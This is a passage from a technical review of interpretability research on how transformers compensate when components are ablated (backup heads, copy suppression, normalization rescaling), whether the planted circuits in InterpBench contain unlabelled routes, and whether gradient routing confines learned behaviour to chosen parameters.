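Other heads can become active after an ablation without preserving the model's answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports this for retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B. These heads copy relevant information from earlier in the text, and which heads do so can change from one generated token to the next. The researchers masked the heads that were retrieving at each step and checked which others began to retrieve. Once they had masked five or more, an average of between 4.5 and 7 of the newly active heads were among the model's 20 strongest retrieval heads overall. Yet accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time they had masked 20, so the new heads evidently couldn't fully compensate. Increased activity after an ablation is therefore not enough to show that a component is a working backup, because it must also help preserve the answer.

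Gong and colleagues applied this stricter standard outside GPT-2 to induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. Rushing and Nanda had informally noticed that these heads didn't seem to be repaired. In eight models from six other families, Gong and colleagues selected candidate backups by how much more important each head became after the main heads were removed. Adding these candidates to an incomplete circuit helped more than adding random heads in all eight models, but more than adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five. This is therefore weaker evidence than the IOI result.

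In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled parts of the input and found that language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters often still gave the right answer. Every component was still working in these tests, so the results do not show that one component can replace another. Garg and Beck describe the problem they study as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

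One of their side experiments comes closer. They ablated four, six or all eight heads in a single layer of a small attention-only transformer trained on number sequences. Accuracy, averaged over the layers they tried, stayed close to its original level. Other layers may have compensated, or the missing heads may have contributed little in the first place. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the earlier studies also measured direct effects.

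### Was the compensation already there?

Two recent studies suggest that much of what looks like compensation is part of the model's normal operation, although the word "backup" implies a component that becomes active only when another fails.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. A layer also cancelled less when the one before it contributed less. Ablating a layer can therefore make the next layer cancel less, which reduces the damage without any new component taking over. However, they did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so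 it does not explain the original backup heads.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually varied the strength of a signal, instead of simply removing it, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge whether statements were true or false. They tested 81 small units downstream of the main signal, most of them single neurons, and 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Of these, 52 opposed the signal, and their opposition weakened as the signal did. The researchers had chosen units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so these counts don't measure how common such opposition is across a whole network.

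Ahmad and colleagues ran the same test on ten heads in the last two layers of GPT-2 small, including six of Wang and colleagues' eight backups. Seven of the ten, including four of those backups, responded in proportion and worked against the name movers' signal. They conclude that what looks like a backup switching on is the release of opposition that was present all along. This challenges the description of these heads as dormant and fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups were already affecting the answer before anyone removed the name movers.

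## What produces the compensation, and is it always a second route?

When ablating a planted component barely changes the output, the component's label is wrong only if another part of the model worked out the answer. Researchers have traced compensation to four mechanisms: the final normalization step, neurons that stop erasing the answer, attention heads that stop suppressing it, and backup heads that start copying it. Only the backup heads clearly supply the answer. The other three change how strongly existing signals reach the output, which is enough to distort any score based on ablation.

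### Normalization enlarges what is left

Before a transformer turns its final residual stream into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger.

Suppose a stream has two dimensions, the first of which supports the right answer, and the logit is ten times the first coordinate divided by the stream's length. One head writes (7, 0) and the rest of the model writes (9, 12).

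- With the head intact, the stream is (16, 12), its length is 20 and the logit is 10 × 16/20 = 8. The head's direct effect is 10 × 7/20 = 3.5.
- With the head zeroed, the stream is (9, 12), its length is 15 and the logit is 10 × 9/15 = 6.

The logit falls by 2 instead of 3.5, although no other component has changed what it writes. Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula for a head with no later components to react to it. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, then

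Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

In the example, S/S′ is 4/3, so the two terms are about 2.67 and −4.67, which add up to −2. The first term compensates by enlarging the whole existing logit, which is usually much bigger than one head's contribution.

To check this in a real model, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 11.2 of Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers of several models, rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe this as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The figure is rough because they limited each token's percentage to the range 0 to 100. They say it could partly mean that rescaling outweighs the head's direct effect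 in about 30% of cases.

Rescaling seems to matter less in the IOI task. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues ablated growing numbers of retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL and found that rescaling never restored more than 0.21 logits. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization factors in GPT-2 small at their original values, the documented backup heads still gained about 80% as much importance as they usually do.

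Rescaling cannot produce an answer by itself, because it multiplies the stream's contribution to every logit by the same positive number and so does not change which answer that contribution favours. If the head in the example had written (16, 0) and the rest of the model (0, 12), zeroing the head would have left a logit of 0 whatever the length of the stream. So if a model still answers reliably after the whole planted circuit is removed, the information must come from outside that circuit. In the original example, the other components had already written 9 in the direction of the answer. If that 9 depends on the input, those components form an unlabelled route that was active before the ablation.

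### Erasure and suppression stop

Some components subtract part of what an earlier component wrote. Suppose P adds x to a logit, and N reads P and subtracts 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Zeroing P also removes N's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the other 0.7x counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It requires N to depend on P, because if both merely respond to the same earlier component, N still subtracts 0.7x when P is zeroed.

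One test for anti-erasure in single MLP neurons ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer. The neuron that repaired the most usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards, even though the layer as a whole almost always helped. A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, where each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the strongest one made up for 10% of an ablated head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases tested.

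The neurons that do this vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda don't report an overall share of the repair for anti-erasure, partly because roughly 40% of the neurons in the layer also changed by small amounts that tended to cancel out. The contributions of the strongest neurons alone can therefore add up to more than the total repair.

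Attention heads can suppress whole words in a similar way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. After the words "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head does this, which the paper calls copy suppression, on ordinary text as well as in IOI. Deleting everything the head did except copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's output.

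In IOI, the name movers predict "Mary" and the negative heads respond by suppressing that prediction. McDougall and colleagues replaced the signal that the negative heads receive from the name movers with one from sentences about unrelated names. The negative heads then stopped singling out the right name and attended about equally to both names in the sentence. To measure how much of the repair this explains, the researchers divided each later component's change in contribution by the total change across all later components. The negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, together accounted for 39%.

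This kind of repair is limited because a head can release only as much suppression as it was applying. In GPT-2 XL, copy-suppression heads normally reduced the correct name's lead by 0.41 logits. Ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads released 0.32 logits of this suppression, which was a third of the total repair of 0.97 logits.

Releasing suppression adds no new information about the answer. Ahmad and colleagues highlight one opposing neuron in each of their four models. According to their fitted lines, when the main signal reached zero, all four neurons opposed the right verdict less strongly but still opposed it.

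An unlabelled suppressor can still make a label incomplete. In an invented model, P is +1 or −1, N writes −P, and the logit is 3P + N. When P is +1, the logit is 2 partly because of N, so if the label omits N, it is false that only the labelled parts affect the output. N is not a backup, because zeroing P also zeroes N and leaves no answer. The usual training check would also miss N, because giving N its value from an opposite input raises the logit from 2 to 4. This strengthens the right answer, so the SIIA stays at 100%.

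### Backup heads copy the name themselves

McDougall and colleagues first separated backup heads from negative heads by comparing each head's contribution before and after they ablated the name movers. The negative heads' contributions started well below zero and moved towards it. The backup heads had no large negative contribution before the ablation, and after it they began adding to the correct name's lead.

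The researchers found the reason in the weights by combining, for 141 names, the matrix that determines what a name mover writes with the one that determines where a later head attends. When the name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to it more, which lowers its logit, and backup heads attend to it less, which reduces how much they raise its logit. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads suppress the correct name less and the backup heads copy it more.

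The two kinds of head also respond to different parts of the name movers' output. The negative heads respond at least partly to the component that directly raises the correct name's logit. Removing that component made little difference to most backup heads, so they must depend on another part of the output, which nobody has identified. In the Pythia models, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected backup heads. This did not reproduce the backup response, which suggests that those heads respond to wider changes in the network.

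Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads start copying names too when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. They think both groups respond to a shared signal that a name needs copying, and that the name movers normally remove this signal after copying the name. If so, the backups duplicate the last step of the circuit and probably rely on the same earlier heads. They still copy the name from the text themselves, so they are a second route for that step.

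Ahmad and colleagues' finding that some backup heads respond in proportion to the name movers' signal is consistent with this. A head that attends to the name less as the signal grows would show the same proportional response. Their result counts against a sudden switch, but the head can still be copying the name. Also, releasing opposition can only bring a head's contribution back to zero, whereas the eight backups together were already helping before the ablation and helped more afterwards.

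Each mechanism's contribution varies a lot, even between models trained on the same data. This table breaks down the repair that Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues measured in Pythia after removing about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. Negative numbers mean a mechanism added to the damage.

| Model size | Released copy suppression | Other attention heads | MLP layers | Final normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
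| 410M | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 |
| 1B | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 |
| 1.4B | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 |
| 2.8B | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 |
| 6.9B | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 |
| 12B | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 |

Most of the repair in the smallest model came from released suppression, while in the next two it came almost entirely from other heads. The researchers counted only two heads per model as copy suppressors, so the column for other heads may include suppression they did not identify. Either way, two models can recover equally well even if only one has a second way of finding the answer.

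### Why training might create redundancy

Researchers first suspected that dropout produces backups, but backups also appear in a model trained without it. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in the Pythia models, which also trained without dropout, though it was weaker than in GPT-2. We can't attribute that difference to dropout alone, because Pythia also uses separate matrices for reading tokens in and writing them out, while GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both.

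Several heads may also do the same job because their sum is more reliable than any one of them. Such an ensemble would explain duplicates that are active in normal runs. But in a simple ensemble, removing one head wouldn't change what the others do, and the damage from removing several would equal the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 small, ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as that sum, so ensembling can't be the whole explanation.

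Backup heads may also have other functions. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads move names in more general text, so they may simply have little to do on the IOI prompts. This helps explain which heads take over, but not why the model has several heads with overlapping abilities.

The iterative inference hypothesis is one proposed explanation for the overlap. It holds that the residual stream contains a draft of the answer and each layer corrects the remaining errors. If an early head fails, a later head can fix the error it leaves. Rushing and Nanda found some support for this when they added some heads' own output back into their input. Those heads then contributed less, as if the correction had already been made, but other heads contributed more. The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain induction heads, which did not seem to be repaired in informal observations, or specialized circuits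 whose parts don't recur across layers.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues found a pattern that fits the idea of later correction. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's average lead over the wrong one overshot its final value partway through the network and then fell back, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. The 410-million-parameter model also applied about 1.1 logits of copy suppression, compared with 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model. During training, the amount of suppression broadly followed the size of the overshoot. This is only a correlation, and the overshoot disappeared when the researchers compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name.

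McDougall and colleagues suggest that suppression heads might prevent overconfidence, counteract careless copying, or stop a model with a shared token matrix from repeating the current token. The last explanation can't account for the suppression heads in Pythia, which doesn't share the matrix. Removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall, which gives some support to the overconfidence theory. But the researchers point out that what a head does in a trained model may not be the reason it formed.

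### Is the compensation an artefact?

Ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce, and training does not prepare it to behave sensibly there. Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that models were repairing themselves deliberately, but they changed their minds when the normalization result showed that repair can be a side effect of changing the residual stream's norm. They now think that many other cases could have equally uninteresting causes. Zero ablation is especially suspect. Zeroing the output of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

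Compensation still occurs under resample ablation, which uses realistic replacement values, and this answers part of the objection. Gong and colleagues also searched for the IOI backups using four kinds of replacement: zeros, averages, values from other prompts, and random values with a matching average and spread. They scored each search by the chance that a documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head. That chance was 0.94 with zeros and between 0.96 and 0.97 with the other three. If the backups were only a reaction to unnatural zeros, the other replacements should have made them harder to find.

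A realistic value for one component may still clash with the rest of the model's computation. Ahmad and colleagues reduced this problem by gradually moving the main signal between its values on two matching prompts, and the response already appeared partway through. They also showed that mean ablation is not always mild. For name mover 9.6, the average fell outside the range between the two prompts' values in 40% of pairs, compared with 8% for name mover 9.9.

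So the objection applies well to rescaling and to some effects of zero ablation, but poorly to the backup heads.

### Which mechanisms could arise in a small planted model?

None of these experiments used planted models, so we have to infer what would produce compensation in one. Rescaling is the safest prediction because it follows from the arithmetic of normalization. It can occur in any planted model with a final normalization step, however carefully the designer chose the training losses.

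Suppressors seem less likely when the task has one definite answer for every input. Overconfidence doesn't increase the loss of a model that is always right, and indiscriminate copying is a problem only in tasks that involve copying. In the invented model with the logit 3P + N, the behaviour and interchange losses would both favour a smaller N, because N weakens correct answers. Training could still stop before N had disappeared.

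Backup heads are harder to predict. A model that learns a single task has fewer other uses for its spare heads, so the shared-function explanation is weaker. Training on the behaviour loss still favours any spare head that helps with the answer, which makes an active duplicate more plausible than a dormant backup. A dormant backup must also detect whether the planted component has produced its output, so it must be in a later layer. A planted head in the last attention layer therefore cannot have a dormant backup head that reacts to its output, although another head in the same layer could duplicate its function.

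## Do models trained on a planted circuit contain unlabelled routes?

Models trained with IIT alone clearly contain unlabelled routes. For SIIT models the evidence is mixed. Replacing the components outside the label one at a time changes almost nothing, but replacing them all together often changes many answers. Most of this evidence comes from an appendix to the InterpBench paper. Some of the changed answers are probably due to damage from the ablation itself, and these are hard to separate from changes caused by information travelling by a second route.

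### What InterpBench contains

Gupta and colleagues describe the collection as 85 models derived from RASP programs and one from a simplified IOI circuit. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from an existing set, TracrBench. Researchers who later used the released files counted 84 program-derived models and two IOI models. Gupta and colleagues may have counted one program twice, since removing consecutive duplicate tokens appears as a task among both the 16 main models and the 69 later ones.

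Most of the planted circuits are tiny. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) annotated every labelled component in the 84 program-derived models to test whether AI agents can work out what each one does. They counted 120 MLP layers and 43 attention heads. The average circuit has 1.94 components and the largest has 10. With only 43 heads across 84 circuits, at least 41 circuits have no attention head.

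Many of the circuits are also identical. After merging each head's query, key and value inputs, Tan and colleagues found that 48 models had the same circuit as one of 8 others. The benchmark therefore covers far fewer circuit layouts than tasks, and a clean result on a one-MLP circuit may not carry over to a circuit with ten parts. Tan and colleagues also found that one of the released models was defective.

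### Replacing one component at a time

Gupta and colleagues' main check is the node effect, the share of interchange interventions on a single component that make the answer wrong. For tasks with a numerical answer, they count a change of 0.05 or more.

To see what the strictness loss adds, they trained a second set of models with its weight set to zero, which is ordinary IIT. In seven randomly chosen tasks, components outside the circuit consistently had large effects in the IIT models and small ones in the SIIT models. Interchanges leave constant offsets unchanged, so the unlabelled components in the IIT models must have carried information the models used.

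A second measure, how far an interchange moves the model's output probabilities away from the right answer, supports the same conclusion. On its scale, 0 means no change and 1 means as far off as running the model on the other input. In five tasks, it clearly separated labelled from unlabelled components under SIIT but not under IIT.

The 16 main SIIT models look very good on these single interchanges. In 15 of them, at least three quarters of the outside components had an effect that rounds to zero. The largest effect of any outside component was 9%, in the model that computes the running fraction of "x" tokens, and the next largest was 4%. Mean ablation gave the same two largest effects. By contrast, swapping any labelled component changed every answer in 11 of the 16 models.

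Natural circuits look quite different on this measure. In GPT-2 small, swapping a component of the hand-found IOI circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it (leaving out the first MLP layer). Gupta and colleagues suggest that the natural circuit may be more spread out or more redundant. SIIT does seem to concentrate a task in the chosen components. But the strictness loss trained these 16 models to withstand single interchanges, so passing this test is weak evidence about any other kind of disturbance.

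### Zeroing components and removing them together

Gupta and colleagues ran two harder tests on the same models. In one, they zeroed each component outside the planted circuit individually. In the other, they ablated all the outside components at once, leaving only the planted circuit, to test whether the label is sufficient. The table gives results for nine of the 16 tasks, with the benchmark's case numbers in brackets. The two middle columns show the worst single outside component in each model.

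| Task | Answers changed by averaging one | Answers changed by zeroing one | Answers kept after averaging all | Answers kept after zeroing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running fraction of "x" (3) | 9% | 42.8% | 0% | 13.1% |
| Opening minus closing tokens (4) | 0% | 100% | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| Copy the input (8) | 1% | 0% | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Remove consecutive duplicates (19) | 0% | 6.7% | 82.9% | 52.7% |
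| Detect spam (20) | 0% | 10.0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Repeat each token incrementally (26) | 0% | 1.3% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Abbreviate each token (29) | 0% | 0% | 74.1% | 89.1% |
| Classify sentiment from emojis (36) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse most words (37) | 0% | 0% | 83.7% | 54.8% |

Zeroing single components had some effect in half of the 16 models. The effect was by far the largest in the opening-and-closing model, the earlier example of a circuit that may need constants from outside. Three quarters of the components outside its circuit each changed at least 16.9% of the answers when zeroed, and a quarter each changed at least 96%. Gupta and colleagues concede that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but they add that many researchers already consider zero ablation unreliable.

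The joint results are harder to dismiss in this way because they also appear under mean ablation. In the copying, repeating and abbreviating models, mean-ablating any one component outside the planted circuit changed at most 1% of the answers, but mean-ablating all of them together changed 26% to 37%. In the same joint test, half of the 14 classification models lost more than a tenth of their answers, and only the spam and emoji models lost none.

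### What could explain the joint losses?

Tan and colleagues point out that the program-derived models have no normalization layers, so no final rescaling step can enlarge or shrink what remains after an ablation, as one can in natural language models.

Constant offsets, which zeroing removes and mean ablation keeps, explain part of the pattern. They fit the single-component results for the opening-and-closing model. They could also explain why the duplicate-removal and word-reversal models lost more answers when all outside components were set to zero than when they were set to their means. But offsets can't explain why the copying and repeating models lost as many answers with means as with zeros, or why the abbreviating model did worse with means.

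Gupta and colleagues looked for offsets more directly. They report that most components outside the circuit with large zero-ablation effects have small outputs that vary little. Their example, a head in the fraction model, is not very convincing, because its output has an average size of 1.51 and a spread of 0.55, more than a third of the average. They also say they do not understand the role of the last MLP layer in a model that counts words by length, where zeroing that layer changed 11% of the answers.

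In the same analysis, many components' direct contributions to the logits correlated with the model's final answer. A weak duplicate would produce this correlation, but so would a component that only reads the circuit's result and repeats it.

Of the possible explanations, redundancy would most damage the labels. If several outside components supply the same information and the circuit needs at least one of them, removing only one has no effect, but removing them all causes errors. Like any test of sufficiency, the joint test would miss a complete duplicate of the circuit, so the spam and emoji models could still contain duplicates even though none of their answers changed.

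We can narrow down where such redundancy could be in the repeating and abbreviating models. The effect tables list only one value for the labelled part of each model, which suggests that each has a single labelled component. That component passed every interchange on the validation data, so outside components working in parallel with it can't override it, even together.

The interchange loss does not test unlabelled components that feed the labelled one, because an interchange pastes in a value that the labelled component computed while those components were intact. The strictness loss does test them, but for these 16 models it disturbed only one component at a time. Both losses could therefore have missed two unlabelled heads that passed the same information to the labelled component.

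Gupta and colleagues favour a third explanation, that ablating many components at once pushes activations outside their usual range. Replacing components with their averages is especially likely to do this, because the full set of averages may match no real input even if each is harmless alone. The labelled components then compute from a state that did not occur in training. If this is the only cause, replacing all the outside components with their values from another real input should do little harm. If the circuit needs information from them, that replacement should cause errors too, often towards that input's answer.

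Neither Gupta and colleagues nor later work reports that test for these 16 models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* reports it for ten of the 69 later models. When the values of everything outside the labelled circuit were taken from another input, the circuits still matched the intact model on 97.33% to 100% of answers. This supports the out-of-range explanation for joint mean ablation, since realistic values evidently do much less harm. But the ten models were trained on different tasks with a different procedure, so we can't assume that the copying or repeating model would also recover.

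The lowest of those figures is also less reassuring than it looks. In that task, the model returns the last element of a sequence and fills the other positions with zeros. Each input has nine scored positions, so answering zero everywhere would be right about eight times in nine. Randomly replacing three quarters of this circuit's edges still left 90.19% agreement. If all the labelled circuit's errors fall on the one position that varies, it gets about a quarter of those answers wrong. The same model's SIIA score of 99.943% gave no sign of a problem this large.

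### Two models worth a closer look

For the fraction model, the share of answers that count as unchanged after joint mean ablation depends heavily on the tolerance. None do at the standard tolerance of 0.05, but 28.9% do at 0.1 and 84.1% at 0.25. The ablation therefore shifted the model's outputs, but most of them only moderately.

Gupta and colleagues give this as context for the zero in their table, and it shows that the zero exaggerates the damage. However, the correct answers are fractions between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.25 is a quarter of the scale. A model that always answered 0.5, regardless of input, would be within 0.25 of every fraction in the middle half of the range. We therefore can't tell from accuracy at such a loose tolerance whether the labelled circuit still tracks the fraction.

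Almost no outputs were within 0.05 of the right value. A systematic shift of every output would explain this better than a fixed guess, which would normally land that close on some inputs. Plotting the outputs against the right fractions would distinguish the two explanations, because the line would slope if the outputs had shifted and be flat if the circuit had lost the information.

The spam detector looks faultless in the joint test, but zeroing the labelled part changed none of its answers, an odd result that Gupta and colleagues don't discuss. Swapping that part changed every answer, and mean-ablating it changed 22%. If the labelled part were the only source of information about the message, the zeroed model would give every message the same answer and get some of them wrong. Taken at face value, the result means that something else in the model can recognize spam.

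The active duplicate in the earlier readout 3P + B1 + B2 behaves the same way. The token embedding is an obvious candidate for the duplicate here, because it reaches the output through the residual stream without passing through any head or MLP layer. SIIT swaps only heads and MLP layers, so no loss tests this path on its own. Spam keywords are also easy to recognize from single tokens.

This is an inference from one row of a table, and a difference in method could undermine it. For the copying task, labelled effects range from 0% to 100% in the interchange table, but the zero-ablation table has a single value, 34.6%, so the researchers may not have counted the same components in both. Anyone with the released model could test the inference by zeroing the labelled component and then swapping the embedding's direct contribution to the output.

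### Labels for edges that training never tested

All of these tests replace whole components, but InterpBench publishes its labels as lists of edges, and discovery methods usually return edges too. SIIT never replaces the signal along a single edge, so training can support the claim that a head belongs to the circuit without showing where the head's output goes. Merging each head's query, key and value inputs before scoring avoids this problem inside heads but leaves the remaining edges between components untested.

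*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* reports this mismatch, which arose when the researchers converted the labels for use in a program that evaluates circuits edge by edge. InterpBench's own evaluator keeps whole components, so everything a kept component writes remains available to all later ones. Keeping only the listed edges can cut off some of those contributions. To reproduce what the labelled components did, the researchers had to keep every outgoing edge of each one. For the model that reverses a sequence if it is sorted, the circuit grew from 30 edges to 587. The other nine circuits started with 9 to 20 edges and ended with 72 to 177.

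The researchers kept all 557 added edges in the largest case without checking which ones mattered, so these can't be counted as 557 unlabelled routes. But the high agreement under joint resampling was measured on these expanded circuits, so it doesn't validate the original edge lists. The expanded circuits also keep the embedding and all its outgoing edges, including any direct path to the output.

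*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three circuit discovery methods tested on 16 InterpBench models missed labelled edges more often than they added unlabelled ones. This is a little indirect evidence against large unlabelled routes, which should have led the methods to add more edges. However, labelled edges that the trained model never uses would also count as misses.

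### Has the newer training procedure helped?

*MIB* (2025), a broader interpretability benchmark, includes an IOI model trained with the three SIIT losses to provide known edges for computing precision and recall. Tan and colleagues used SIIT to extend InterpBench, and their experience suggests that the procedure often fails. Of their 30 candidate tasks from TracrBench, one program did not compile within the time limit and 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on held-out inputs, which left eight tasks.

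A model's wrong answers don't show whether it has backups, and the check that the eight surviving models passed tested their answers, not their components outside the planted circuit. However, the failure rate suggests that published SIIT models are a selected group, those in which the competing losses happened to settle. Gupta and colleagues had noticed that some tasks were much more sensitive than others to the random seed and to the weight of the strictness loss.

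It is still unknown whether the random-subset swaps that Evan Anders proposed reduce backups. Gupta and colleagues report only accuracy, IIA and SIIA for the 69 models trained with the swaps, and there appears to be no published test that compares backups with and without them. The good results under joint resampling come from models trained with the swaps, but their training also differed in other ways, including the optimizer settings and a falling learning rate. Nobody ran the same test on models trained the old way.

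The duplicate-removal task appears in both lists, so it would allow a more direct comparison. The older model kept 82.9% of its answers when all outside components were averaged and 52.7% when they were zeroed. The newer entry has perfect scores for accuracy, IIA and SIIA, but the paper gives no joint ablation results for it.

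## Does confining what is learned to chosen parameters prevent a second route?

SIIT plants a circuit by penalizing wrong answers after swaps, so it can miss routes that the swaps never disturb. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) takes a more direct approach, letting examples of a chosen behaviour update only chosen parameters. If no other parameters learn from those examples, a second route is unlikely to form elsewhere. In the most relevant experiment so far, removing the chosen parameters eliminated the behaviour, but routing did not determine which of those parameters produced it.

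### Deciding which parameters learn

In ordinary training, backpropagation works backwards from the model's error to compute a gradient for every parameter, and an optimizer then adjusts them all. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by weights, called masks, that depend on the training example. If a node v feeds into later nodes u, the routed gradient at v is

g(v) = Σ α(v,u) × g(u) × ∂u/∂v, summed over every u that v feeds into.

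Here ∂u/∂v is how much u changes when v does. Setting α to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 on an edge stops the gradient there. The masks do not affect the forward pass, so every part of the model still contributes to the answer.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons for the material they want to confine, and treat each training example according to its label:

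- An example labelled as that material runs through the whole model. Training computes all the gradients, sets those outside the reserved region to zero, and updates only the region.
- An unlabelled example trains the whole model as usual.
- An example known to be unrelated runs with the region set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.

Zeroing the region after training should delete what was learned there. Cloud and colleagues' original version masks activation gradients instead of parameter gradients. Shilov and colleagues point out that this masking still lets labelled examples update the matrices that write a layer's output to the residual stream.

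A toy model shows how a second route can form or fail to form. Suppose weight *a* is inside the region, weight *b* is outside, and the output is (*a* + *b*)*x*, which should equal *x*. Both weights start at 0, and training uses *x* = 1, squared error and a learning rate of 0.1. The first labelled example gives both weights a gradient of −2, but the mask blocks the update to *b*, so *a* rises to 0.2 and *b* stays at 0. After many such steps *a* is close to 1, and an unlabelled example then produces almost no error, so *b* barely changes. If one unlabelled example comes first instead, both weights rise to 0.2. Later labelled examples then raise *a* to 0.8, and *b* remains an active duplicate that supplies a fifth of the answer.

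Cloud and colleagues use "absorption" for the favourable outcome, in which features in the region also help with unlabelled examples, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn them.

Routing also doesn't determine how the weights within a region divide the computation. In the toy example, if the region contains two weights, a₁ and a₂, then the pairs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) all give the right answer. One weight may produce the whole answer, the two may share it, or one may partly cancel the other. The mask determines where the model can learn the behaviour, but the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. SIIT, by contrast, trains each labelled component to behave like a particular variable.

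### Blocking updates does not keep information out

A region can carry information about examples it never learned from. Cloud and colleagues showed this with a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructs the images from them. They routed digits 0–4 to one half of those numbers and digits 5–9 to the other. To see what the second half contained, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all the digits from that half alone.

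With extra penalties that kept the code small and its halves uncorrelated, this decoder had an average pixel error of 0.33 on digits 0–4 and 0.07 on digits 5–9. Without the penalties, the errors were 0.09 and 0.08. The second half had received no updates from digits 0–4, yet it described them almost as well as the digits it had learned from. An unrouted network trained only on digits 5–9 gave much the same result, presumably because features that describe some digits also describe others. (These figures come from versions with a separate main decoder for each group of digits.)

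The extra decoder shows that the information was available, but not whether the network used it. But in a transformer, any later component can read what an earlier one writes to the residual stream, so a second route could use this information.

### How much the rest of the model learns

Shilov and colleagues measured how much the rest of a model learns when some labels are missing. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and confined the Spanish to a small region. In their largest model, with 64 million parameters, the region was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, zeroed the region after training, and measured how well the rest of the model predicted Spanish.

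To interpret this loss, they trained ordinary models on the same English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, and found the amount that gave the same loss. They define leakage as

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the routed run.

With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the 64-million-parameter model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the ablation, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Discarding the labelled Spanish instead would give 100% leakage by definition, because the model would learn normally from the unlabelled Spanish.

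Leakage is a useful measure of second routes because it tests what the model can do after the region is ablated, so it would include dormant backups that the ablation switches on. But the figures may be somewhat low, because ablation can make the model assign extremely low probabilities to the right words even when it retains some information about them. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this elsewhere but not in the leakage measurements. Leakage was also higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, which is discouraging for benchmarks built from small transformers. Labeling the region as the only route requires zero leakage.

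To test labels with natural errors, they also confined biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An automatic classifier labelled whole articles, so facts about biology also appeared in articles labelled as something else. At any given level of general performance, SGTM removed more biology than filtering out the biology articles did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore the lost performance, the same as with the broader filter, but only 50 steps after a standard method for removing knowledge from a trained model. If the rest of the SGTM model had contained a nearly complete but suppressed copy of the knowledge, it should have recovered much faster.

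Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended this to larger models in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, routing specialist knowledge into removable modules in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. After they deleted a module, the model performed on that module's subject about as well as a model that had never trained on the subject. Their method still isolated the knowledge better than filtering did when half the labels were missing. They leave open what happens when label errors are not random, for instance when the labels consistently miss one form of a behaviour.

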